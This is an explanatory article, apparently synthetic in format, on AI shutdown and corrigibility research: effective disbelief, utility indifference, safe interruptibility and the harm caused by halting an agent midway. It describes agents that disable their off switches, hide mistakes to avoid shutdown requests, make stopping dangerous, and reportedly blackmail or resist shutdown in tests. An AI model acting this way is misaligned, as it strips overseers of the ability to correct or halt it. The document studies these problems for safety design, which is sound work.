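# Agents that act as if they cannot be interrupted, and the danger of stopping them midway

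## Why an agent would plan as if it will never be stopped

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, such as driving a car to an address or clearing a backlog of warehouse orders. People who build agents want to be able to stop them, and researchers have proposed several designs that leave an agent no reason to prevent this. In some of these designs, the agent chooses its actions as if it will never be stopped, so it also ignores any damage that stopping it would cause.

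Suppose an automated car can reach its destination by either of two roads. The motorway is quicker, but it has no hard shoulder, and other traffic is likely to hit a car that stops in its lane. The other road is slower but has a lay-by every few hundred metres. If the car's planner assumes it will finish every trip, it will always choose the motorway, because lay-bys help only on trips that someone interrupts. If an operator then orders a stop while the car is in the middle lane, the car obeys at once, as its designers intended, and becomes a stationary obstacle in fast traffic.

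### The terms

Research on this subject mostly uses the terms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical score. The *state* is the situation at a given moment. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for an action or an outcome, and the *expected value* of a policy is the average total reward it would bring, weighting each possible course of events by its probability. An ideal agent follows the policy with the highest expected value. When researchers write that an agent "wants" something or "has a reason" to do it, they may mean only that doing it raises the expected value.

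An *interruption* is any outside intervention that ends or overrides what the agent is doing before it has finished. A *halt* is an interruption after which the agent does nothing more, even though its surroundings keep changing. Cutting the power to a self-driving car's computer halts the car, whereas a safety driver who takes the wheel only interrupts it, because someone is still in control. *Halt harm*, written h(s), is the damage that a halt in state s would cause, regardless of how likely a halt is there. It is high in the middle lane of a motorway and close to zero in a car park, so the car park is a *safe stopping state*.

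### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the usual statement of the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its programmers, and study a shutdown button as the simplest example of correction. An agent solves the shutdown problem if it shuts down when someone presses the button, does not prevent or cause the press, builds other agents only if they obey the button too, and otherwise pursues its normal goal.

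Developers have good reasons to want a stop button. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists several: the goal may contain a mistake, the agent may generalise the goal wrongly from its training examples, or the developer's preferences may change. Any of these can come up at any time, so the order to stop can arrive at any point in a task.

An agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. A sufficiently capable one resists simply because it predicts that there will be fewer paperclips if it is switched off.

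Hudson models the same reasoning as a small game. The agent can take its best action, which scores U if completed, or it can unplug the off switch first and reach the same outcome with a score of U − c, where c is positive but smaller than U. It also chooses whether to follow or ignore a stop request, and it scores 0 if it stops. When the human will want a stop, the agent scores highest by taking its best action and ignoring the request. If the designers make ignoring impossible, unplugging the switch becomes the best choice, because U − c is still more than 0.

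An agent can have reason to unplug its off switch even if a stop is not certain. Suppose the human orders a stop with probability p and the agent cannot ignore the order. Leaving the switch alone is then worth (1 − p)U, where U is the value of finishing the task. Unplugging it is worth U − c, where c is the value lost by unplugging. The agent therefore does better by unplugging the switch whenever pU is greater than c. If U is 100 and c is 2, a 3 per cent chance of a stop is enough.

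Soares and colleagues show why a fixed reward for shutting down, an obvious fix, is fragile. If the reward is too low, the agent will accept some loss on its task to keep anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed, and an agent that cannot reach the button itself might do something alarming so that the programmers press it. The right reward equals the value the agent could have earned by carrying on, which the designers do not know in advance. That value also changes as the agent works, so a windfall halfway through the job makes the original reward too small.

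### Taking the stop out of the calculation

One family of answers changes how the agent treats p, the probability of interruption. If the agent chooses as though p were zero, it loses c by unplugging the switch and gains nothing, so it has no reason to resist and nobody has to forbid resistance. This is called *effective disbelief*, which means choosing actions as if a particular event, here the interruption, could never happen.

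An agent can effectively disbelieve that it will be stopped while accurately predicting the probability of a stop, if its goal gives that probability no weight in its choice. Soares and colleagues analyse such an agent and prove that, until it observes the button, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues the normal goal and believes nobody will press the button. Other agents disbelieve more literally. Q-learning, a standard method that values each state by the best continuation available from it, leaves interruptions out of that estimate; in Arbital's words, such a system "cannot conceive of being interrupted". According to the article, this probably would not carry over to a very general AI system, which would presumably understand what an off switch does. Both kinds of disbelief lead to the same choice of road.

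The trouble is that p multiplies something besides the lost reward. Suppose the goal does count the damage from a halt, and take a plan with a single state s in which a halt might come. An honest valuation of the plan is

(1 − p)U − p·h(s).

If p is zero, only U remains. This removes h(s), which is the main difference between the motorway and the road with lay-bys.

Restoring the true probability does not by itself solve the problem. An agent that counts both terms gains p(U + h(s)) by disabling its off switch, where before it gained only pU. The more weight it gives to the harm of a halt, the more it gains from making halts impossible, so its incentive to do so is strongest on the stretches of road where a halt would do the most harm. The central difficulty of the subject is that designers want the car to account for a possible halt when it picks a road but not when it decides what to do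 about its off switch, and the same probability governs both decisions.

Even an agent that expects to be stopped may not care about the consequences. A car that expects interruptions but is rewarded only for arriving promptly will treat stopping in the middle lane as no worse than stopping in a lay-by, because both prevent it from arriving. For the car to prefer the lay-by, it must predict the harm that stopping in the middle lane could cause, and its reward must penalize that harm.

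### Resistance, accidental obstruction and harmful obedience

Three different faults can spoil a stop, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

Work on the shutdown problem was meant to remove resistance, in which an agent tries to prevent a stop because it would lower the agent's score. The agent disables the switch, hides information that would prompt someone to use it, or tries to influence the people in charge of it. Hudson cites evidence that language models may go as far as blackmail to avoid shutdown.

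An agent can also obstruct the button by accident, without any such motive. If it is indifferent to the button, it has no reason to avoid breaking it. A warehouse robot, for example, might drag a pallet across the cable carrying the stop signal because that is the shortest way to the loading bay. Hudson concedes in a footnote that the proposed design does not strictly discourage actions that block a correction without setting back the agent's goal, so the people who install the signal should make sure that disrupting it would set the goal back. Soares and colleagues found a worse form of the same weakness. They imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, writing the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. This takes a little extra work, and under the design they examine,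 the agent will not give up any progress on its task, however small, to do it.

The car in the middle lane is an example of harmful obedience, in which an agent complies with an order to stop and the compliance injures someone. A good off switch does not prevent this. Holtman (2019) gives self-driving cars as a case where corrigibility is often easy to achieve, since the maker can include an emergency off switch. That is fair as far as resistance goes, because present-day cars do not resist being switched off. But the switch works just as well on a motorway as in a car park, and the easier it is to use, the more often someone will use it in the wrong place.

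Common statements of the shutdown problem do not rule out this fault. *The Shutdown Problem* describes a button whose signal makes the agent shut down immediately. Nayebi (2026) requires that the agent shut down willingly when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. A car can meet all three conditions and still endanger people by stopping abruptly in the middle lane.

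Soares and colleagues saw the problem but set it aside. Their model assumes that the programmers already have a satisfactory description of what shutting down should involve, which they call unrealistic. At the end of the paper, they return to the building site and ask whether the agent should drop control of its heavy machinery the moment the signal arrives, which could endanger anyone nearby. They also ask whether it should first take apart whatever it has begun to build, which would require some part of the agent to keep running for hours or days after the order to stop. An operator watching this would have no quick way to tell a careful wind-down from a refusal. An agent designed to avoid the harm of stopping abruptly can therefore easily appear to be resisting shutdown, or use the wind-down to hide that it is.

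The fault can also occur on a much larger scale than one vehicle. Hudson points to a scenario that Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, in which AI systems become so embedded in society that shutting them down would do more damage than the harm they have begun to cause. In the terms used here, h(s) has grown large in every state the system can reach, so no safe stopping state remains. Even a perfectly obedient system would be little help, because nobody would dare to order it to shut down.

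### Where the idea comes from

Arbital credits the first technical proposal for the shutdown problem to *Utility indifference*, a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. It proposed adjusting the agent's rewards so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Arbital now regards that version as flawed, for much the same reason that the construction machinery goes wrong. The agent gets a larger compensating bonus if its plan would be disastrous after a press, so it acts as though the disaster did not count.

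The 2015 paper, which Armstrong co-wrote, built a variant of the scheme and proved the equivalence with disbelief. It also briefly noted that a further version of Armstrong's avoids the failure with the machinery but still leads agents to act as if they held incorrect beliefs, and so to take bad gambles. Choosing the road without a shoulder is one such gamble, though milder than the paper's own example, in which an agent builds a small arm to press its shutdown button whenever a coin lands the wrong way. The agent acts as if the button will not be pressed, which would mean the coin must land the right way.

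*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists "ignorance" among the ways of countering an agent's drive to preserve itself. This category covers agents that behave as if they were certain not to be shut down or modified, an idea the review traces to a 2016 paper by Everitt, Daniel Filan and others. The review also lists "indifference", which covers adjustments to the reward, and "uncertainty", which covers agents that are unsure of their own goal and treat a human's decision to switch them off as information about it. It adds that Armstrong had shown ignorance to be equivalent to indifference "in a certain sense", so a hazard that comes from ignoring the possibility of being stopped can also appear in designs that aren't described in terms of ignorance.

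It is unclear who first described the hazard using a car on a fast road. The 2015 building site example is similar, with machinery in place of traffic. The requirement that stopping an agent do no harm became explicit later. Hudson recounts that in 2023 Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed that a corrigible agent should shut down on request, keep the human informed enough to request shutdown whenever it would be beneficial, and ensure that people can shut it down without causing harm. Hudson's design addresses only the first condition and leaves the other two to the *base goal*, the task goal the agent has before any change to make it accept shutdown. Under this design, the agent still takes whatever actions best serve the base goal when no stop takes effect, so a car whose base goal rewards only a quick arrival will still take the motorway.

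## Working out what a halt would cost

Before a designer can write the harm of a halt into an agent's base goal, someone has to work out how large that harm would be at each point of the task. Researchers studying the shutdown problem often assume this work has been done. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), for example, describes a corrigible system as one that will not work against its operators "when safe shutdown procedures are already designed and ready to execute".

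### Going through the plan

We go through the steps of the plan in order. At each step s, we suppose that the agent does nothing from then on, and trace what happens around it until somebody else has taken control or the situation has settled. The damage done by then is h(s).

In an invented example, an agent on a building site controls a crane and a robot arm. The crane lifts a concrete wall panel off a lorry, swings it over a pavement, stands it on its footing and lets go. The arm then fixes the props that hold the panel upright.

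| Where the halt comes | What happens next | h(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel hooked, still on the lorry | The lorry waits | Close to zero |
| Panel hanging over the pavement | The brake holds it, and someone has to close the street | High |
| Panel on its footing, hook still attached | The crane holds it up | Low |
| Hook released, props not yet fixed | The next gust may topple it | Very high |
| Props fixed | Nothing | Close to zero |

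The agent should fix the props before letting go, because that order avoids the worst state in the plan, shown in the fourth row. Letting go first frees the crane a minute sooner, so it looks like a good idea if the agent always finishes.

The figures depend on exactly what a halt does. Cutting the power to a crane, for example, will drop its load if the brake needs power to hold, but not if the brake clamps shut when the power fails. Operators may also have milder options than cutting the power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to provide a graded series, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination, and an assessor should work out the harm of each separately. The same document defines interruptibility as the ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point. It makes whoever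 controls the agent's execution environment responsible for reverting the agent's effects where necessary, so h(s) should also include the work of reverting them.

The figures also depend on how long the halt lasts before someone steps in. A panel left hanging over the pavement for ten minutes closes a street, but one left there over a stormy weekend might fall. An assessor who assumes that someone will step in quickly should be able to say who that would be.

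The harm h(s) excludes the reward lost on the unfinished task, because the valuation (1 − p)U − p·h(s) already drops U when a halt occurs. Counting the loss again would make every halt look worse than it is. It also excludes the likelihood of a halt, because the valuation already multiplies the harm by p. h(s) has to be in the same unit as the task reward. This can be uncomfortable when the harm is an injury and the reward is a few minutes saved, but an agent that trades one against the other needs an exchange rate, and it's better if someone has chosen it deliberately.

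### Where the harm tends to lie

Some states are safe only while something keeps controlling them. A car at speed needs steering, and a suspended load needs something to hold it up. Harm can begin within seconds of a halt, and it usually grows with speed, height or the number of people nearby. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives the example of a system in charge of an electricity network, which may be dangerous to switch off directly. A car can drive to a car park before it stops, but a network has no equivalent, so its controller can be stopped safely only when another is ready to take over.

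Other plans are safe to stop before they start or after they finish, but dangerous to stop in the middle. A car with worn brakes can usually still be driven slowly to a garage, but halfway through the brake replacement it has no brakes. Similarly, a patient may be able to wait weeks for an operation, but not with the incision open. Progress is a poor guide to h(s) in these plans, because an agent that has done 90 per cent of the work may be in a worse state than one that hasn't started. Designers can shorten the dangerous period, for example by having the agent lay out every new part before it removes an old one.

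A halt can also cause harm by breaking commitments that other people already rely on. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent might tell the usual courier not to come because it will send its own van for the blood samples. If someone halts the agent before it books the van, the samples spoil, even though none of the agent's equipment is in a dangerous position. An assessor who looks only at the equipment will miss this, so they also need to find out what other people have stopped doing because they expect the agent to do it. This kind of harm tends to build up over months, as people give up their alternatives.

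### The Fast and Slow routes

The two roads from the opening example can now have numbers, which are purely illustrative. The motorway, Fast, is worth 10 if the car finishes the trip and −1000 if someone halts it on the way. The road with lay-bys, Slow, is worth 9 if finished and −1 if halted. With a 1 per cent chance of a halt, the values are

Fast: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1000 = −0.1

Slow: 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 1 = 8.9.

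If the chance of a halt is p, the expected value of Fast is 10 − 1010p and that of Slow is 9 − 10p. The two are equal at p = 0.001, so Slow is better whenever the chance of a halt is above 0.1 per cent. An agent that assumes no halt compares 10 with 9 and takes Fast, whatever the true chance is. If the true chance is 1 per cent, Fast is worth 9 units less than Slow, although the agent expects it to be worth 1 unit more.

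The break-even point has a simple general form. If one plan earns ΔU more than another when finished and does Δh more harm when halted, the two are equally good at

p = ΔU / (ΔU + Δh).

An assessor can use this to judge how precise the estimate of harm needs to be. If the harm from halting on the motorway were 100 instead of 1000, the break-even point would move from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, and an agent facing a 1 per cent chance of a halt would have no reason to prefer either road. If the chance of a halt were 5 per cent, Slow would be better on either estimate, so the error wouldn't matter.

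### How counting the harm creates a motive to resist

Now suppose the agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected value that uses the true chance of a halt and counts the full 1000. It can disable the stop for a penalty of 0.05.

| Plan | No chance of a halt | 0.1% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8.99 | −0.1 |
| Slow | 9 | 8.99 | 8.9 |
| Disable the stop, take Fast | 9.95 | 9.95 | 9.95 |
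| Disable the stop, take Slow | 8.95 | 8.95 | 8.95 |

At a 1 per cent chance of a halt, the best plan is to disable the off switch and take Fast, which scores 9.95. An agent that counts the harm of a halt therefore still takes the motorway, as an agent that ignores halts does, but it disables its off switch first. The agent that ignores halts leaves its switch working, though stopping it on the motorway is dangerous.

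Even a small risk of a halt creates this dilemma. In this example, a chance of about one in 20,000 makes disabling the stop worthwhile. If the chance were 1 per cent, the agent would leave the stop alone and take Slow only if disabling it cost more than 1.1. Designers can try to raise that cost, but Hudson points out that they cannot specify every way of blocking a signal, partly because an AI may notice channels that humans missed.

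In Hudson's experiments, simple learning agents acted on this motive. In a small simulated grid, the agent had to cross a tile that sent an authorised shutdown order nine times in ten, but it could first take a detour to press a button that disabled the tile. When the agent had no way to refuse an order, it learned to press the button in 40 of 64 training runs in one version of the grid and 51 of 64 in another. Shutting the agent down harmed nothing in the grid, so the lost reward alone was enough to produce this behaviour.

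The same problem arises with other numbers. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a theorem that Elliott Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem*. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. Halt harm makes the outcome of a press worse, so it pushes the agent towards preventing one.

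*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a related result about agents that maximise a single stream of reward. It considers a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, shut itself down or replace all its future rewards with a high constant. No single reward function meets all the criteria of Soares and colleagues across the whole class, though one could still work in a particular environment. The paper instead proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

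Thorstad doubts that the theorem supports all the conclusions people have drawn from it. One of its six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so. Thorstad argues that an agent that respects people's wishes would care, at least once someone has asked it to stop. The request is also evidence, because the person may have seen a danger that the agent missed.

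That argument concerns what an agent does after a request, whereas the car in the example disables its stop in advance. But an agent that expects its operators to have good reasons could apply the same thinking before it sets off. Suppose it believes that on the 1 per cent of trips when someone would order a stop, carrying on would do harm X. Disabling the stop and taking Fast is then worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01X − 0.05,

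which is below the 8.9 for Slow if X is more than 95. This agent leaves its off switch alone and takes the road with lay-bys, as its designers wanted.

So the dilemma has a way out, but it depends on how often the agent thinks its operators are mistaken. If it thinks that nine stop orders in ten are mistakes, and that carrying on after a mistaken order is worth the usual 10, it will not interfere with the stop only when the harm prevented by the one correct order exceeds 1,040. An agent that trusts its operators this little may be the one they need to stop.

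It is also unclear how far present AI systems behave like these maximisers. Thorstad discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Halting a model between maths problems harms nobody, so the test doesn't show whether a model would resist more when a halt would do damage.

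### Three conditions for relying on shutdown

Carey and Everitt set out what must be true before a person can rely on shutdown. In their notation, H = 0 means a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system, including any agents it has created, has shut down. U is the person's utility, and π is the agent's policy.

Their conditions are obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience means that the system is certain to shut down properly if the person requests it. Vigilance is about the person, though the agent has to ensure it: the person must request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect letting the agent continue to be worse than stopping it. An agent that hides its mistakes to avoid a shutdown request fails this condition. Caution requires that shutdown itself be harmless:

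E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The formula requires the person's expected utility to be at least zero, meaning a neutral outcome, if the agent follows its policy π and shuts down whether or not anyone asked it to.

Without caution, an agent can satisfy the obedience and vigilance conditions and still do harm, by making shutdown more harmful than letting it continue. Suppose an agent will do damage of 500 if it carries on, but has arranged things so that switching it off would do damage of 1000. A vigilant person has no reason to request shutdown, so the agent never disobeys, and the person loses 500. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has an expected utility of at least zero for the person. Obedience and vigilance ensure that the person does at least as well as if the agent had shut down, and caution ensures that shutting down is worth at least zero.

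With the illustrative numbers, Fast fails the caution condition because a halted car is worth −1000. Slow also fails, by 1, if zero means no loss. But Carey and Everitt let the designer choose what zero stands for, so a designer who can accept a loss of 1 can set the threshold there, in which case Slow passes and Fast still fails.

Caution is a looser test than a table of halt harms because it uses an average. Suppose a halt could come in any of 100 equally likely states. If the person gains 15 in 99 of them and loses 1000 in the other, the average is 4.85 and the agent passes. Carey and Everitt suggest treating a longer task as a series of separate shutdown problems, one for each moment, which makes a single dangerous minute harder to overlook. U also includes any good the agent has already done, so an agent that has done 2000 worth of good before the halt can pass with an h(s) of 1000.

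Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, offer another way to include the requirement. They model shutdown as reaching one of a set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave, and they note that a designer can choose to count only harmless shutdowns as safe. They then ask whether an agent that reaches a safe state in testing will still do so in a slightly different setting. For agents that are close to optimal, they prove that a small enough change in the setting adds at most about one step to the expected time to reach a safe state. The guarantee fails if the new setting contains an unsafe state that closely resembles a safe one. For a car, that might be a live lane that looks like a hard shoulder.

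Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward subject to all three conditions. Applied directly, it needs the person's true utility function, and they concede that a designer who had that would have much less use for shutdown instructions. Estimating h(s) for a particular plan is a smaller task, since recognising that a concrete panel shouldn't fall on a pavement doesn't require a complete theory of human values.

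Carey and Everitt also examine two indifference methods: Armstrong's utility indifference, which uses compensating rewards, and causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. They prove that both can produce agents that meet the conditions, though with a weaker form of obedience for utility indifference. In the proof for utility indifference, they assume that every policy open to the agent is cautious, while for causal indifference they assume this of the policies the method selects.

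Caution has to be assumed because of what the two methods maximise. Until a request arrives, a utility-indifferent agent acts as if none will, so it compares 10 with 9. A causally indifferent agent does plan for a request. It adds the task reward it expects if nobody requests shutdown to a separate shutdown reward it expects if somebody does, and its actions cannot change the weight of either. It therefore has a reason to stay able to shut down, and it avoids creating other agents that would refuse to. But in Carey and Everitt's version, the shutdown reward is zero if the system shuts down and a large penalty if it doesn't. A car that stops dead in the middle lane has shut down, so Fast scores 10 + 0 and Slow scores 9 + 0. The agent takes the motorway unless its designers also include the harm caused by halting in its rewards.

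## Which agent designs ignore the cost of a halt

Both indifference methods that Carey and Everitt studied send the car down the motorway unless its designers include the harm of a halt in the rewards. A designer can check other proposals by asking what each one assumes about the stop and how much weight it gives to a half-finished task. Under four of five such proposals, the agent chooses the motorway on the earlier figures (Fast is worth 10 if finished and −1000 if halted, Slow 9 and −1). Under the fifth, Elliott Thornley's, the agent can take the road with lay-bys, but only if its preferences cover what happens after someone has switched it off.

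### Learning as if no interruption will come again

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for fetching boxes from outside, which is the more important task. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Learning from these interruptions gives the robot more reason to stay inside and sort boxes. Orseau and Armstrong consider this a fault because nobody intended the interruptions to be part of the task. They want the robot to learn as if it will not be interrupted again.

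To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's choices. Their scheme has a rule I(s) that determines when an interruption begins, a probability θ that the agent responds to it, and an interruption policy π_INT that picks the actions while it lasts. The interruption policy might back the robot away from a cliff edge, or stop all its motion. If π is the policy the agent follows when left alone, the probability that it takes action a in state s is

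θI(s)·π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s))·π(a|s).

They call π safely interruptible if, for any rule and any interruption policy, there is a schedule for θ, rising towards 1, under which π ends up doing as well as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions. So π has to become equally good at uninterrupted driving whether the interruption policy steers the car to the hard shoulder or stops it dead in the middle lane. The damage an interruption does can therefore have no lasting effect on which road π prefers.

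Under the schedule for θ, the agent sometimes ignores the button during training, which matters to anyone assessing such a system. It does so because an agent that was always stopped at the same spot would never find out what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that θ = 1 − c′/log t rises slowly enough, where t is the number of steps so far and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms and c′ at its maximum of 1, the agent still ignores about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps, and a smaller c′ lowers that figure.

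Q-learning meets the definition without any change. It keeps a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action in each state, and after every step it moves the entry for the action just taken towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in s′.

Suppose an operator stops the car in the middle lane and a lorry hits it. The car's learning algorithm records the −1000 against the action "stop" in the state "middle lane". To calculate the value of joining the motorway, the algorithm uses only the best action available in the middle lane, which is to drive on, worth 10. The car would never choose to stop there itself, so the penalty doesn't affect its choice of road, however often the crash happens. Orseau and Armstrong prove the general result for settings with a finite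 number of states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action.

This works only if the log records the stop as the agent's own action. If the operator cuts the power and the log records "drive on" followed by a crash, Q-learning will treat the crash as a hazard of motorway driving. It will value Fast at −0.1 and take Slow, but it will also have learned that a working off switch lowers its score. Orseau and Armstrong make interruptions part of the agent's behaviour so that they don't look like part of its surroundings. Two teams using the same algorithm could therefore get cars that choose different roads if they log stops differently.

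Sarsa, another standard method, differs from Q-learning only in that it uses the next action the agent actually took instead of the best one. An interruption may have forced that action. The forced stop then counts towards the value of being in the middle lane, and in turn towards the value of joining the motorway.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that this makes Sarsa fail their definition, using an example much like the choice of roads. An agent can stay where it is, undisturbed, for a reward of 0.9 a step. Or it can move to a place where the reward is 1 a step but where interruptions, at least half the time, force it to take an action with no reward. With a discount of 0.5, moving is worth 2 without interruptions and less than 1.75 with them, while staying is worth 1.8 either way. Sarsa learns to stay. That counts as a failure because the agent would be giving up 0.2 if the interruptions ceased,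 but the same behaviour in a car would mean taking the road with lay-bys.

"Safe Sarsa" makes a small change to the Sarsa algorithm. When an interruption forces an action, Safe Sarsa updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead. The values then converge to what they would have been without interruptions, so the agent no longer prefers the option with fewer interruptions.

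The repair addresses a real problem, because Sarsa's caution was indiscriminate. The interruptions in the example hurt nobody, and the agent avoided them only because they reduced its reward. An agent like that will also disable its off switch if it can. But the repair also removes the useful part of the caution, because the update treats a harmless stop and a crash the same way.

The problem extends beyond simple algorithms. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that learns to behave almost optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run such an agent. Better foresight wouldn't make it more careful about where it might be stopped. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every algorithm can be made safely interruptible, and mention policy search, which adjusts a policy directly, as a doubtful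 case. The usual methods for training language models with rewards are forms of policy search, so the theorems don't establish how those models behave.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" ends by considering scheduled interruptions, such as one that comes every night at 2 a.m. or one announced in advance. Ideally, the agent would prepare its current tasks so that the interruption does as little damage as possible, but an agent that learns as if no interruption will come has no reason to do so. The paper says that handling scheduled interruptions may need "a completely different solution".

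### Records that end at the halt

The best argument for keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns is a two-car example in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017). Adam rides in front of Bob on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars learn by trial and error, with a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for driving too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely despite the penalty. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely.

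Adam's brake still works, and neither car has disobeyed anyone. But Bob's car has learned to keep h(s) so high that Adam no longer uses the brake. This would not have happened if Bob's car had learned nothing from Adam's braking. An agent that learns from interruptions may therefore learn to make stopping dangerous, as well as to avoid places where stopping is already dangerous.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that a method that is safe for one agent may not be enough for two cars, because each car also learns from the other's interruptions. They require that the agents keep exploring, and that what an agent learns from a step, given its current values, state and action, does not depend on how likely interruptions are. Q-learning meets the second condition if every agent can see what all the others do.

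It fails if each agent sees only its own actions. In one counterexample, two agents each pick 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match. Interruptions push the first agent towards 0 and the second towards 1. If the second agent currently prefers 1, the chance that the first earns a point by playing 0 is (ε/2)(1 − θ), where ε is the rate at which agents try random actions and θ is the chance of an interruption. The first agent can't see that someone has interrupted its partner, so it learns that playing 0 rarely earns a point.

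They propose giving every agent a signal at each step that shows whether any agent was interrupted, and deleting the steps where one was. They prove that independent learners with this filter meet the definition.

The filter also deletes the cost of a halt, which they do not discuss. The crash happens during the interruption, so the filter removes it and leaves only motorway trips that went well, each worth 10. Q-learning at least had the −1000 somewhere in its table, but no algorithm can recover it from the filtered data. Even unaltered Sarsa, the only method so far that avoids the motorway, would choose the motorway if it learned from these data.

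El Mhamdi and colleagues do warn that if people interrupt only when the agent is about to arrive in a particular state, deleting those steps makes that state look unreachable. Their proof rules this out by assuming that interruptions depend on the agent's state and action, not on what happens next. Human supervisors often break that assumption. A safety driver who grabs the wheel when the car starts to skid is reacting to the result of an action, so deleting the interrupted steps would remove the skids but keep the times the car got round the bend, making the bend look safer than it is.

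A team can end up with the same gap without choosing to delete anything. Cutting the power to a car's computer may also end its log. By the usual convention, whatever follows the end of a record is worth zero, so a halted trip scores 0 instead of −1000. Fast is then worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and Slow 0.99 × 9 = 8.91, so the car takes the motorway. It also gains by disabling its stop first, since that scores 9.95. This is worse than deleting the interrupted trips altogether, because the data still show that a halt forfeits the reward for arriving, but not that anyone was hurt.

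The missing information has to come from a roadside camera or separate recorder that keeps running after the halt, or from an accident report. Someone then has to match it to the last state in the car's log.

### Replacing the outcome with a constant

Both of these approaches change how an agent learns. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) instead changes the reward of an agent that plans with an accurate model of the world. It shows exactly what is needed to make such an agent act as if an event could never happen.

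They explain the idea with a coin. An agent certain that a coin will land tails would bet on tails at any odds. So would an agent with accurate beliefs whose reward is fixed at some constant whenever the coin lands heads, because in that case the bet makes no difference to it. To produce effective disbelief in an event Z, the designer replaces the reward R with

R′ = c if Z happens, and R if it does not,

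where c is any constant. If Z has probability p whatever the agent does, a plan is worth pc + (1 − p)V, where V is its expected reward given that Z doesn't happen. Neither p nor c depends on the plan, so the best plan is simply the one with the highest V. An agent that believed Z impossible would choose the same one.

When Z is a halt, the construction replaces the original reward for every halted trip, including the −1000, with c. With a 1 per cent chance of a halt, Fast is worth 9.9 + 0.01c and Slow 8.91 + 0.01c, so the car prefers Fast by 0.99 for every value of c. If a designer had worked out h(s) for every stretch of road and built it into R, this step would erase it.

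The proof also requires that the agent have no influence over whether Z happens, a condition that Armstrong and O'Rourke call "unriggable". An off switch that the car can disable fails this condition. With c = 0, leaving the switch alone is worth 9.9 and disabling it is worth 9.95, so the car disables it. If c is above 10, the car would rather be halted than arrive. To avoid both problems in this example, c has to lie between 5 and 10, which makes it the kind of fixed shutdown reward that Soares and colleagues found fragile. The construction suits stops triggered from somewhere the agent can't reach, such as by a random draw on a remote server.

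When an agent switches from one reward or behaviour to another, they add a corrective reward equal to what the agent would have received by carrying on, minus what it now expects. A car that has just received a stop order in the middle lane gets 10 − (−1000) = 1010. This brings its total back to 10, so the car has no reason to avoid the order or to be somewhere safer when it comes. They show that Sarsa can be corrected in the same way, by adding the difference in value between the action the agent would have chosen and the one forced on it. The corrective reward grows with the harm, which is the flaw that Arbital identified in Armstrong's first proposal.

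Disbelief can also make an agent more careful, depending on which event it disbelieves. In one example, a robot gives wristbands to concertgoers who are old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. Staff check the age of only one person in a hundred, so the robot gives everybody a wristband. If it disbelieves that staff will skip a check, it acts as if they will check everyone, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are old enough.

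The equivalent for the car would be to disbelieve in uninterrupted trips. It would then compare only the scores for interrupted trips, −1000 and −1, and take Slow. But it would prefer to stay parked, which scores 0, and it would no longer care whether a finished trip is worth 10 or 9. Choosing a road well requires considering both finished and interrupted trips, and disbelief always removes one of them from the comparison.

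### Hudson's transformation and what "interruptible" requires

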